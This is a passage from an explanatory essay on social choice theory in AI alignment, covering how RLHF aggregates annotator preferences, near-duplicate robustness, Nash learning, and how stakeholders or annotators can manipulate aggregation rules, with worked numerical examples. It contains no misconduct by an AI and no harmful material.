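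If some answers appear in more comparisons than others, overtaking a common answer counts for more than overtaking a rare one. The penalty for reversing a pair then depends on which of the two answers moves up, so it isn't symmetric and is no longer a distance.

The last step of training can greatly enlarge a narrow lead. In the ideal case, the trained language model gives each answer a probability proportional to

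(its probability before training) × *e*^(*k* × *r*(*y*)),

where *k* grows as the company weakens the penalty. If B and C were equally likely before training, B becomes twice as likely as C at *k* = 10 and 34 times as likely at *k* = 50, although a single Borda point separates them. Skipping the separate reward model doesn't avoid this. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that direct preference optimization, a popular method that does so, is equivalent to RLHF in their idealized setting.

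### Majority labels give a different rule

Many developers first replace the votes on each pair of answers with a single label, the majority's choice, and treat the disagreement as noise. The proof still works, though the fit now needs a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite. Every win rate becomes 1 or 0, so an answer's average win rate is the share of its rivals that it beats by majority. Ordering answers by this share is called the *Copeland rule*. C beats both of its rivals, B beats one and A beats none, so using majority labels changes the top-rewarded answer to C.

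Copeland also minimizes the number of majority verdicts that would have to flip for an option to beat all its rivals. But a 10 to 9 verdict counts as much as a unanimous one, so this number doesn't measure how far people's opinions would have to move.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that RLHF with majority labels always puts a Condorcet winner first. Ordinary RLHF does the same when each pair has only one label, which is common because labels cost money, and they give this as a reason why RLHF works well in practice. But the guarantee applies to the recorded labels, not to the preferences of the whole population. If each pair gets one label from a random person among the nineteen, C wins both of its comparisons 28% of the time and B wins both of its comparisons 30% of the time. The three labels form a cycle another 25% of the time.

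### Few comparisons and shared parameters

In practice, the number of comparisons is limited. The language model often writes new answers for each comparison, so a given answer may appear only once. Its win rate is then 0 or 1, and its score depends mostly on how annotators judged similar answers. With one comparison per annotator, the data also can't distinguish people who are all indifferent between two answers from people who split evenly into two camps with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator would be enough to recover the mix of views, under some assumptions about the structure of those views. Some datasets also leave out examples on which annotators disagree, so the most contested questions never enter the profile. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticize this practice in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*.

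A real reward model can't score each answer independently, because one set of parameters produces all the scores. Suppose a very crude model scores an answer by multiplying its number of sentences by a constant θ. Every annotator ranks a ten-sentence answer first, a one-sentence answer second and a padded two-sentence answer last. The best fit is θ ≈ 0.39, because a positive θ predicts both comparisons with the ten-sentence answer well enough to outweigh the error on the third comparison. The padded answer therefore scores higher than the one-sentence answer, even though every annotator prefers the one-sentence answer. Since the annotators all hold the same ranking, that ranking is the nearest stance under any distance, but the reward model doesn't reproduce it.

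Better features don't necessarily solve the problem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. It proves that, under a wide family of fitting methods that includes the usual one, the reward model can reverse a preference that all the annotators share, even when a weighted sum fits each annotator's own ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy extended this result to richer reward models in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Neither paper shows how often the failure happens. Developers also often train the features along with the weights, which the simplest version of the result doesn't cover.

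### Near-duplicate answers

A language model often writes the same few answers again in different words, and Borda scores depend on how many versions of each answer are in the pool. Suppose ten annotators rank three answers:

| Number of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y by 7 to 3, Y beats Z by 7 to 3, and Z beats X by 6 to 4. Now the language model adds a paraphrase of Z that all the annotators find exactly as good as the original, so the two split their votes 5 to 5. The Borda points change as follows:

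| | Without the paraphrase | With the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| X | 7 + 4 = 11 | 7 + 4 + 4 = 15 |
| Y | 3 + 7 = 10 | 3 + 7 + 7 = 17 |
| Z | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 3 + 5 = 14 |
| Paraphrase of Z | – | 6 + 3 + 5 = 14 |

The highest reward moves from X to Y, although nobody's preferences have changed. Y easily beats Z while X loses to Z, so each extra copy of Z helps Y. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) use a noisier version of this profile to prove that standard RLHF is not robust to near-duplicates.

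Their repair measures distance between answers instead of between people's views. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures the straight-line distance between the lists. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. When the program fits the rewards, it multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers. An exact copy of Z takes half of Z's weight, so a win over either version counts half. X then has 7 + 2 + 2 = 11 points and Y has 3 + 3.5 + 3.5 = 10, so X wins again.

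When a new answer is nearly a copy of an existing one, the weight can be split very unevenly between them. In one of Procaccia and colleagues' examples, the new answer gets a weight of 0.395 and the existing one falls from 0.375 to 0.025. This does little harm, because annotators treat the two answers almost alike and their combined weight changes only slightly.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the repair on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to write them and to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art overtook it when they added near-duplicates. With weighted fitting, the rewards barely changed. They don't claim the experiment shows how common the problem is, and human annotators might respond differently.

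The proof that the repair works assumes that annotators judge nearby answers similarly, which may not hold in ethics. "Tell the police" and "don't tell the police" share most of their words, and if an embedding places them close together, the program will treat opposite policies as nearly identical. A designer who adopts the repair must also defend the choice of distance measure.

### Training without a single score

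Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range can reveal a disagreement that an average hides. They tested the method on data in which some annotators had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no labels showing which standard was used. It detected the conflict between the two standards. Penalizing answers with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to favour the harmful answers that users obtain by tricking a chatbot.

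*Nash learning from human feedback* drops the score. It looks for a mix of answers, with a probability for each, that does as well as possible against the strongest opposing mix. One mix beats another if an annotator is more likely to prefer a random answer from the first to a random answer from the second than the reverse. If there is a Condorcet winner, the best mix consists of that answer alone, so Nash learning picks C for the nineteen annotators and blue for the five people ranking colours. For the ten annotators whose majorities form a cycle, the solution is 40% X, 20% Y and 40% Z. Each of the three answers wins half the time against this mix.

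Exact copies don't disturb the result, since Z and its paraphrase share the 40%. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can disturb it, however close they are. If even a slight majority prefers the original Z to the paraphrase, the original gets the whole 40%.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a training algorithm in which the language model competes against a blend of its current and initial versions. With a penalty for moving away from the initial version, the problem has exactly one solution, which the algorithm reaches in a simplified setting. The paper also reports experiments on summarizing text.

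Gölz and colleagues compare the two approaches by the average utility they deliver. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and prefers *y* to *z* with probability σ(β × (*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))), so a higher β means more consistent choices. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

| | Without a penalty | With a penalty |
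|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

At β = 5, a person who assigns two answers utilities of 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Nash learning then achieves at least 40% of the best achievable average utility, while the proven minimum for RLHF without a penalty is about 16%. When there are many possible answers, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee more than Nash learning does.

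The exponential loss occurs only in an unusual combination of circumstances. Suppose nearly everyone loves one answer, finds a second passable and sees no value in a third, which a tiny minority loves. If most comparisons include the popular answer, the rewards of the other two depend mainly on how often each beats it, and the minority's votes can put the third answer ahead of the second. Now suppose the language model almost never wrote the popular answer before training and the penalty keeps it from starting. It will then write the third answer, which is useless to almost everyone. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again including Haghtalab, responds with a finer analysis of RLHF that limits how extreme the rewards can be. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists Nash learning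 among several alternatives whose links to social choice are still partly at the preprint stage rather than settled practice.

Nash learning doesn't protect minorities when there is no cycle. If 60% of annotators prefer one of two answers, it gives that answer every time. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a language model could instead give the two answers 60% and 40% of the time. When there is a cycle, as in the three stakeholders' views on Early, Late and Never, Nash learning gives each policy a probability of one third. Both kinds of mixture suit a request for a poem better than a decision about calling the police. If the chatbot picked a policy at random for each case, it might report one user and not another who had written the same words.

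## How the result can be manipulated

The examples so far assume that people report their views honestly. But someone who knows how the designer will combine the answers can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their view. Social choice theorists call this *manipulation*. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their view, whatever the others report.

Conitzer and Walsh start *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* with an example in which three people vote on a, b and c under plurality, with ties going to the option that comes first in the alphabet. The first person ranks a first, the second ranks b first, and the third prefers c to b and b to a. If the third person votes honestly, all three options tie and a, their last choice, wins. They can make b win by ranking it first instead.

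The nineteen stakeholders from the catalogue of voting rules (3 ABC, 4 ACB, 2 BAC, 4 BCA and 6 CBA) have similar opportunities. Two people are enough to change the winner under each of the main rules:

| Rule | Honest winner | Who misreports | What they report | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | Two of the BCA group | CBA | C, by 8 first places to 7 |
| Borda | B | Two of the CBA group | CAB | C, by 20 points to 19 |
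| Kemeny | C | Two of the BCA group | BAC | B, at the top of a ranking with a total distance of 25 |

Under plurality, the two BCA stakeholders abandon their favourite to stop A, their last choice. Under Borda, the two CBA stakeholders keep their favourite on top and push its main rival to the bottom. Under Kemeny, C is initially the Condorcet winner, but the two BCA stakeholders rank A above C, which makes A beat C by 11 to 8. This creates a cycle of majorities, which the Kemeny rule breaks in favour of B.

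In each case, the first misreport produces a tie and the second breaks it. Whichever way the designer breaks ties, one of the two misreports changes the winner by itself, so a single person can also have an opportunity to manipulate the result.

Misreporting can also backfire. If five of the six CBA stakeholders report CAB under Borda, A wins with 21 points, ahead of C with 20 and B with 16, even though A is the option those five like least.

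### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that a better counting rule can't remove the problem. Their theorem applies to any rule that meets three conditions:

- Stakeholders may submit any ranking of the options.
- The rule always picks exactly one winner.
- At least three options can win, each in some profile.

Every such rule is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation.

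The first step of a proof shows why strategyproofness is so demanding. Suppose a strategyproof rule picks *x*, and one stakeholder then changes their ranking without moving *x* below anything it used to beat. If the winner changed to *y*, a stakeholder who originally preferred *y* to *x* would have gained by submitting the new ranking from the start. A stakeholder who originally preferred *x* would still prefer it, and would gain by going back to the old ranking. Either way, a false report would help them, so *x* must still win. The winner therefore can't depend on how people order the losing options among themselves. This is close to Arrow's condition on third options, and it leads to a dictator in much the same way.

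The theorem applies to distance rationalization in general. In all four standard consensus classes, an option wins if everyone submits the same ranking with that option on top, so every option can win. Therefore, with three or more options and a rule for breaking ties, any method that picks the nearest consensus can be manipulated, whichever distance it uses, unless one stakeholder's top choice always wins.

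*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that rules which respect Condorcet winners are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging. The Kemeny example shows one reason. Stakeholders who prefer B to C already count for B in the contest between the two, so lying can't help B beat C. When there is a Condorcet winner, they can get B chosen only by creating a cycle, as the two BCA stakeholders did. Under Borda, manipulators don't need a cycle, because moving a rival down their ranking always lowers its score.

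### What computational hardness protects against

Even if a designer can't make manipulation impossible, stakeholders might find it too difficult to work out. Lecture slides by the computer scientist Nisarg Shah list rules for which finding a successful misreport is NP-hard, including the single transferable vote but not plurality, Borda or Maximin. Under Borda, a stakeholder can try to manipulate the result by ranking the option they want first, then the others from the fewest points to the most. A stakeholder whose true ranking is CBA would then report CAB.

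Computational hardness is weak protection against manipulation even where it exists. Shah points out that it guarantees only that some cases are difficult. With a fixed number of options, manipulators have fast methods for many rules, and for many rules fast methods succeed on almost all profiles. Walsh also discusses simple greedy methods and average-case results that weaken the protection. With three policies there are only six possible rankings, so a stakeholder can try them all. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, marks answers this way, by calculating the outcome of every possible report and checking whether the model found the best one.

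When the list of options is long, the Kemeny rule is hard to manipulate partly because its result is hard to compute, but the designer has to compute that result too.

Ignorance of other people's views may be a better safeguard. *The Geometry of Manipulation*, which gives a quantitative proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, defines manipulation for a voter who knows everyone else's ranking. A member of a small panel may know almost that much. A respondent in a large survey usually won't, but a published opinion poll can show which two options are ahead, and that is often enough to manipulate a plurality or Borda vote.

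### One number

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order. When the options are points on a scale, many rankings are implausible. If each stakeholder has an ideal point and likes other points less the further they lie from it in either direction, their preferences are *single-peaked*, and a strategyproof rule is possible.

Suppose five people's ideals for the importance of privacy, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The consensus value is the median, 0.3, when *p* = 1; the mean, 0.38, when *p* = 2; and the midpoint between the extremes, 0.5, when *p* = ∞.

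- *Mean.* The person whose ideal is 0.4 can report 0.5 and move the mean to exactly 0.40. In a group of *n*, someone who wants the result *t* only has to report *n* × *t* minus the sum of the other reports. If the scale has no limits, this works for any *t*.
- *Midpoint.* The person at 0.9 moves the midpoint by half of any exaggeration, so reporting 1 raises it to 0.55. People in the middle can also take part. The person at 0.4 can report 0, become the new lowest value and pull the midpoint down to 0.45.
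- *Median.* The person at 0.9 can't raise the median, because it stays at 0.3 whatever number above 0.3 they report. Reporting a number below 0.3 would lower it, which is worse for them. The same argument protects the median from people on the other side.

The economist Hervé Moulin analysed this property of medians in 1980. It also holds for groups that coordinate their reports, and for a weighted median if the designer fixes the weights in advance.

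The problem with the mean gets worse when everyone misreports. With reports of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, nobody in this group can gain by changing theirs, and the mean is 0.40. This is not far from the honest result, but the designer has five extreme reports, although three of the five people held views between 0.2 and 0.4. The midpoint, which is the consensus at *p* = ∞, would be 0.5 in any group where at least one person wants less than 0.5 and another wants more, because one would report 0 and the other 1. Strategic reporting therefore removes nearly all the information from this consensus.

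With an even number of people, designers often take the median to be the midpoint of the two middle values, which restores the incentive to exaggerate. If two people's ideals are 0.2 and 0.6, the result is 0.4, but the first person can lower it to 0.3 by reporting 0. Moulin's solution was essentially to add a fictitious voter so that there is always a single middle value.

The median's resistance to manipulation also depends on preferences being single-peaked. Suppose the person at 0.9 dislikes half-measures and would rather have 0.2 than 0.3. They can then move the median to 0.2 by reporting 0.1.

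### Several numbers at once

A value system has many entries, so it needs a version of the median that works in several dimensions. One is the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to everyone's points. It is where the pulls balance if each person pulls toward their own point with the same force, however far away they are. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, note that a minority can't move it wherever they like, whereas one person can do this to the mean.

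Simple exaggeration doesn't affect the geometric median. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) explains that the median doesn't move if someone's point moves directly away from it, because the point still pulls in the same direction. However, a stakeholder can sometimes bring the median closer to their true view by reporting a point that lies in a different direction.

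Suppose three people report their views, and the first person's point is so far to the right that it always pulls the result horizontally. Three equal pulls cancel only when they are 120° apart, so the result must lie on a fixed slanting line through the second person's point. The third person can move the result along this line by changing their report. If they report honestly, the result lands where the line makes a 60° angle with the direction to their ideal. By misreporting, they can move it to the point on the line nearest their ideal, which is about 87% as far from that ideal as the honest result.

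El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in other cases the possible gain has no limit. The largest gains occur when the other voters' views lie almost along a single line, as they do when one issue is much more polarized than the rest. The best misreport then lies closer to that line than the person's true view does. If many people misreport this way, opinion looks even more polarized than it is, which gives others a stronger reason to do the same. For a large group whose views are spread fairly evenly in all directions, the proven limit on the gain is small. Stretching the scales to even out opinion could help, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable stretching always exists and how to calculate it.

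The other version, the *coordinatewise median*, takes the median of each entry separately. It is strategyproof if people care about their distance from the result on each entry, because nobody can bring an entry's median closer to their true value by misreporting it. But the medians may not make sense in combination. In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, three people divide a budget and submit (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinatewise median is (0, 0, 0), which leaves the whole budget unspent. If the numbers were the importance of privacy, safety and autonomy, all three values would get zero weight. The geometric median gives each item one third.

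Coalitions can also manipulate the coordinatewise median. If the first two people both report (½, ½, 0), that becomes the result, and each of them ends up about 0.71 from their ideal instead of 1. The third person's distance rises from 1 to about 1.22.

According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, Kim and Roush showed in 1984 that, in two dimensions, only generalized versions of the coordinatewise median are strategyproof, treat everyone alike and respond continuously to people's reports.

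Repairing an incoherent result makes manipulation possible again. Yes/no judgments are an example, since the majority answer to each question is the median of zeros and ones. In the earlier example of 101 stakeholders, the median rule led to an alert about a user because the majority against alerting had the smallest margin, 19. That majority included 27 people who thought that such a risk would justify breaking confidence but that the user was safe.

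Now suppose nine of the 27 falsely say that the risk wouldn't justify breaking confidence. The margin on that question falls from 35 to 17, so the median rule overrules that majority instead, and the chatbot stays silent. The nine get the verdict they wanted by lying about a reason. A consistency check wouldn't catch them, because their false answers are coherent.

### What averaging does to a minority

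The system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from Moral Machine data averages people's preference weights. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied how this averaging affects a minority, first when everyone reports their preferences honestly and then when people may misreport them.

Their model has two groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights. They treat each list of weights as an arrow of length 1, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number wouldn't change which outcome scores higher. If the minority is a share α of the population, the combined arrow points in the direction of

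α × (minority's arrow) + (1 − α) × (majority's arrow).

They also assume that dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction. Two arrows then disagree about a share of the dilemmas proportional to the angle between them. Among the disputed dilemmas, the minority gets its way in a share equal to the angle between the combined arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For an honest minority of 30%, this gives:

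| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 12.5% |

Averaging always gives the minority less than its proportional share, and the shortfall grows as the groups move apart. When the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, they largely cancel, and what remains points mostly in the majority's direction.

A minority can do a little better by misreporting its views when the majority is honest. It can turn the combined arrow by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is about 25° for a minority of 30%. In the 150° case, it reaches this maximum by understating its disagreement rather than exaggerating it, reporting a view only about 115° from the majority's. It then wins 16.9% of disputes instead of 12.5%.

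However, whatever the minority reports, the majority can respond with an arrow that makes the combined arrow match its own true one. Feffer and colleagues looked for an *equilibrium*, a pair of reports where neither group could do better by changing its own. In every equilibrium, the minority reports an arrow at right angles to the majority's true arrow, the majority tilts its report the other way to compensate, and the majority wins 100% of disputes.

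An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. This limit falls as the groups get closer in size, from about 155° for a minority of 30% to about 125° for a minority of 45%. Above the limit, one group always has a reason to change its report, so the outcome never settles.

The model is deliberately simple. Real groups aren't uniform, and Moral Machine visitors answered dilemmas instead of submitting weights. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members wouldn't need to coordinate, but each would need to know the direction of the combined arrow and the size of the groups. The model's fixed arrow length also rules out a form of exaggeration that the real system allows. In the fitted models, people who answer very consistently get larger weights, so a strategic visitor could gain influence by following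 one rigid rule. The result for honest reports is more worrying because it doesn't require anyone to act strategically.

Feffer and colleagues examine several alternatives:

- *The coordinatewise median* removes the incentive to lie in their model. But more than half of the people submit the same arrow, so that arrow is the median and the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest.
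- *The geometric median* resists extreme reports better than the mean, but isn't strategyproof in general.
- *Random dictatorship* picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody has a reason to lie, since a report matters only if it decides the outcome. A minority of 30% wins 30% of disputes on average.
- *Deliberation* gives people a chance to discuss a question before or alongside the vote.

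Random dictatorship looks best in theory, but Gibbard, who studied such methods in 1977, thought it left too much to chance. People may also object to having a stranger's view decide who survives a crash, even if their own view was equally likely to be picked. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a better formula alone won't reconcile conflicting values.

### Strategic annotators

Researchers have asked the same questions about reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator who wants a chatbot to favour certain views can label answers to push it towards them. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example with two annotators and two features, which could be frankness and caution. The first annotator values only frankness and the second only caution.

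| | Frankness | Caution | Total, honest reports | Total, first annotator lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Answer b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A method that maximizes the total value to both annotators picks answer a. If the first annotator pretends to dislike caution as much as they like frankness, the method picks answer b instead, and their benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

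Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single dishonest annotator can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. In their example, the annotator gains influence by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. They also use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with *k* annotators and no further assumptions, any fully strategyproof method can end up with only 1/*k* of the best achievable average benefit. A dictatorship, for example, might satisfy one annotator and nobody else.

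Their own method allows annotators a small incentive to lie. It fits a separate reward model for each annotator, takes the coordinatewise median of the weights, and chooses the behaviour that does best under a pessimistic estimate of that median. The possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per annotator. But the guarantee assumes that the language model can adjust each feature independently. That is doubtful for frankness and caution, since a franker answer about a dangerous topic is often less cautious.

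*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable result for ordinary training under different assumptions. In its model, the trained system chooses between two answers, and the questions it faces in use resemble those in its training data. The paper proves that the system then affects everyone's welfare, on average, as if it picked a random annotator for each question and copied that person's choice. If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, the training is strategyproof, because a false label only makes an answer the annotator likes less more likely.

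Annotators who sometimes hesitate can gain by sounding surer than they are. Suppose someone slightly prefers one answer and would honestly choose it 70% of the time. By choosing it every time, they make the system give that answer more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a stronger exaggeration always helps more, so no level of exaggeration is optimal.

Their favourable result also depends on the system giving both answers some of the time. A company that trains a model hard towards the highest reward gets the Borda winner instead, at least in the ideal case, and Borda is vulnerable to the misreport in the first table. If two CBA annotators label A as better than B, the top reward moves from B to C.

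Designers who want a strategyproof method could settle each question by a separate vote, or use random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that both work in their model. The model avoids the usual impossibility result by assuming that people's benefits from different questions add up, which fits poorly where questions are linked, as in the decision about the alert. They also prove that random dictatorship can lose nearly all of the achievable welfare if a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. On data about kidney patients, food donations, the Moral Machine and language-model answers, the loss was limited because this pattern didn't arise.

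These results describe what annotators could gain by lying, but not how often they lie. A paid annotator may have little interest in how the chatbot turns out. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect more trouble from activists, companies and politicians, who already have reasons to influence which content an algorithm promotes.

### Manipulation without false ballots

A strategyproof rule only removes the incentive to misreport. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, uses a much broader definition of manipulation, which covers any action that changes society's combined values to suit the person who takes it. Baum sorts such actions by the decision they affect, and by whether they take place when people design the system or when they use it:

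| | During design | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing: whose views count | Include only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement: how designers learn views | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation: how designers combine views | Gerrymander | – |

*Choosing who counts.* If the designer leaves out two of the six CBA stakeholders, B beats C by 9 to 8 and becomes the Kemeny winner. A rule that seems technical can also change the result by excluding people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from training data, a reasonable way to improve quality. For 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority's judgment about whether content was harmful. A company could defend either version of the data, so it could choose the one whose results it liked.

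Baum gives more extreme examples. Because of the genocide of Indigenous peoples, a system that counts everyone alive today gives their values less weight than it otherwise would. In a hypothetical case, one country builds a powerful AI system that will follow the values of all living humans, and a second country attacks the first so that only its own people's values remain. If AI systems had standing, someone could outvote everyone else by copying the software many times.

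*Changing people's values.* After successful propaganda, people report their new views honestly, so a test for false answers wouldn't detect it. The designer's choice of distance affects whom a campaigner should try to persuade. For the five people with ideals from 0.1 to 0.9, a campaigner who wants a slightly higher median should target the person at 0.3. Under the mean, shifting anyone by a given amount has the same effect, and under the midpoint, only the people at 0.1 and 0.9 matter at first. Changing people's values isn't always wrong. Baum counts ethics teaching as manipulation in this broad sense and thinks it should be encouraged.

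Adding an option can change the winner under Borda. Suppose somebody proposes a slightly worse version of C, and all nineteen stakeholders rank it just below C. C gains 19 points from beating the new option, while A and B gain 9 each. C then wins with 39 points to B's 30, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. The new option doesn't change the winner under the Kemeny rule, because C was already the Condorcet winner. In language-model training, whoever supplies the answers for comparison has similar power, though reweighting near-duplicates can limit it.

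A designer who has seen the nineteen honest rankings can make any of the three options win by choosing how to measure distance. Counting people who must change gives A, counting swaps to a shared first choice gives B, and counting swaps to a shared ranking gives C. For the five numerical ideals, the choice of distance can give 0.3, 0.38 or 0.5. Each choice has a respectable justification, so the designer's motive is hard to detect. Baum warns that designers could pick an ethically defensible method for an ethically indefensible reason.

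A company could reduce this risk by publishing its distance, consensus class, weights and tie-break before it collects anyone's views. Random dictatorship needs part of this to be strategyproof, since Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that people's weights don't depend on their reports. But publishing the method early makes it easier for stakeholders to work out how to benefit from lying, so it suits a median better than a Borda count. A designer who can predict the answers from earlier polls could also still manipulate the result.

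Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good manipulation from bad. They can't get that standard by combining society's values, because the result would depend on the same decisions the standard is supposed to judge: whose values to include, how to measure them and how to combine them.

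## Does being nearest give a stance authority?

Even if every stakeholder reports honestly and the designer doesn't care who wins, someone who dislikes the resulting stance can still ask why it should govern the AI system. Being nearest is a poor justification, since almost any rule for choosing a stance picks the nearest one under some measure of distance. A better justification would be that the nearest stance is probably correct, or that it requires people to give up the least.

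### The nearest stance as the likeliest truth

The argument from truth has four premises:

1. One of the possible stances is morally correct.
2. Each stakeholder's view is an attempt to identify that stance, and their errors are independent.
3. The further a view lies from the correct stance, the less likely a stakeholder is to hold it.
4. The AI system should act on the stance that the recorded views make most likely.

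Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules*, give the third premise an exact form. If the correct ranking is *r*, a stakeholder reports the ranking *v* with probability

*c* × *e*^(−*d*(*v*, *r*)),

where the constant *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under swap distance, each extra swap makes a report about 0.37 times as probable. Because the errors are independent, the probability of the whole profile is the product of the individual probabilities:

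*c*^*n* × *e*^(−[*d*(*v*₁, *r*) + ... + *d*(*v*ₙ, *r*)]).

This probability is largest when the sum in the exponent is smallest, so the likeliest ranking is the nearest one. For numbers, the likeliest value is the mean, which minimizes squared gaps, if errors follow a bell curve, and the median, which minimizes plain gaps, if very large errors are more common. Choosing between the mean and the median therefore involves a factual claim about how people's errors are distributed.

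The derivation needs *c* to be the same for every *r*. It is the same for rankings if the distance treats all options alike, but it may not be for linked questions. In the example about alerting someone, only four stances are coherent. The other three are at Hamming distances 2, 2 and 3 from yes–yes–yes, but 1, 2 and 2 from yes–no–no. If people never submit incoherent answers, *c* is therefore larger when yes–yes–yes is correct, at 0.76 instead of 0.61. The original three stakeholders' views tied at a total distance of 4, yet yes–yes–yes is 1.9 times as likely to be correct as either of the other two.

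Elkind and colleagues asked which voting rules fit both readings:

| Rule | Is there an error model? | Is there a votewise distance? | Can one function serve as both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes, through strong unanimity | Yes |
| Plurality | Yes | Yes, through strong unanimity or unanimity | No |
| Borda | Yes | Yes, but only through unanimity | No |
| Single transferable vote | No | No | No |

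Plurality fails the last test because of the triangle inequality. Suppose three stakeholders rank the options ACB and two rank them BCA. Plurality orders options by their number of first places, so ABC would have to be the nearest ranking. Its total distance is 3 × *d*(ACB, ABC) + 2 × *d*(BCA, ABC), while the total for ACB is 2 × *d*(BCA, ACB). Going from BCA to ACB directly can't be longer than going through ABC, so ACB's total is at most 2 × *d*(ACB, ABC) + 2 × *d*(BCA, ABC), which is always less than ABC's. An error model can still produce plurality's order, but only if its measure of error isn't a distance.

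A designer who uses Kemeny can therefore appeal to either truth or consensus with the same function. Standard language-model training produces the Borda order in the ideal case, so a company that relies on it can't do the same. Borda has an error model, but Elkind and colleagues see no simple interpretation of it.

### Whether moral errors cancel out

It matters a great deal whether stakeholders formed their views independently. For the nine stakeholders who ranked Early, Late and Never, the nearest ranking put Late first. If the three who ranked Never first all took their view from the same teacher, they count as one piece of evidence instead of three, and the likeliest ranking becomes Early–Late–Never. In large surveys, even weak dependence has a strong effect. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million answers is about as reliable as the average of ten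 independent ones.

Combining people's views can make the result less reliable when their errors point the same way. If 101 people answer a yes/no question independently, each with a 60% chance of being correct, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. Gabriel (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and that people today may be making similar mistakes. Robinson (2023) compares moral theory with physics in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, noting that a popular vote on physics would produce "folk physics".

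The error model may be right, but nobody can measure its accuracy without first settling some of the moral questions. A researcher can find out how often the public is right about physics by checking its answers against experiments, but the same check for ethics requires a list of correct moral answers, and a designer with such a list wouldn't need the survey. In discussing the wisdom of crowds, Seth Baum makes the related point that saying a crowd gives better moral answers requires a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd.

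The fourth premise is also weaker than it looks, because the stance most likely to be correct may still be unlikely to be correct. Suppose each of the nine stakeholders orders each pair correctly with probability 0.6, and all six rankings were equally plausible beforehand. The nearest ranking, Late–Never–Early, then has a 37% chance of being correct. Late has a 61% chance of being the right first choice, Early 21% and Never 18%. Now suppose that if Early is right, choosing anything else causes a moral loss of 10, and that every other mistake causes a loss of 2. The expected loss is about 2.5 for Late and 1.6 for Early, so the designer should choose Early. Robinson describes a rule of this kind, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which weighs the probability of each moral view and how much is at stake if it is true. A designer who accepts that rule will sometimes reject the nearest stance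 even when it is the most likely to be correct.

### The nearest stance as the smallest concession

The argument from compromise doesn't need a correct answer. Its premises are:

1. Every stakeholder's view has an equal claim on the AI system.
2. The distance between a person's view and the stance measures how much that person concedes.
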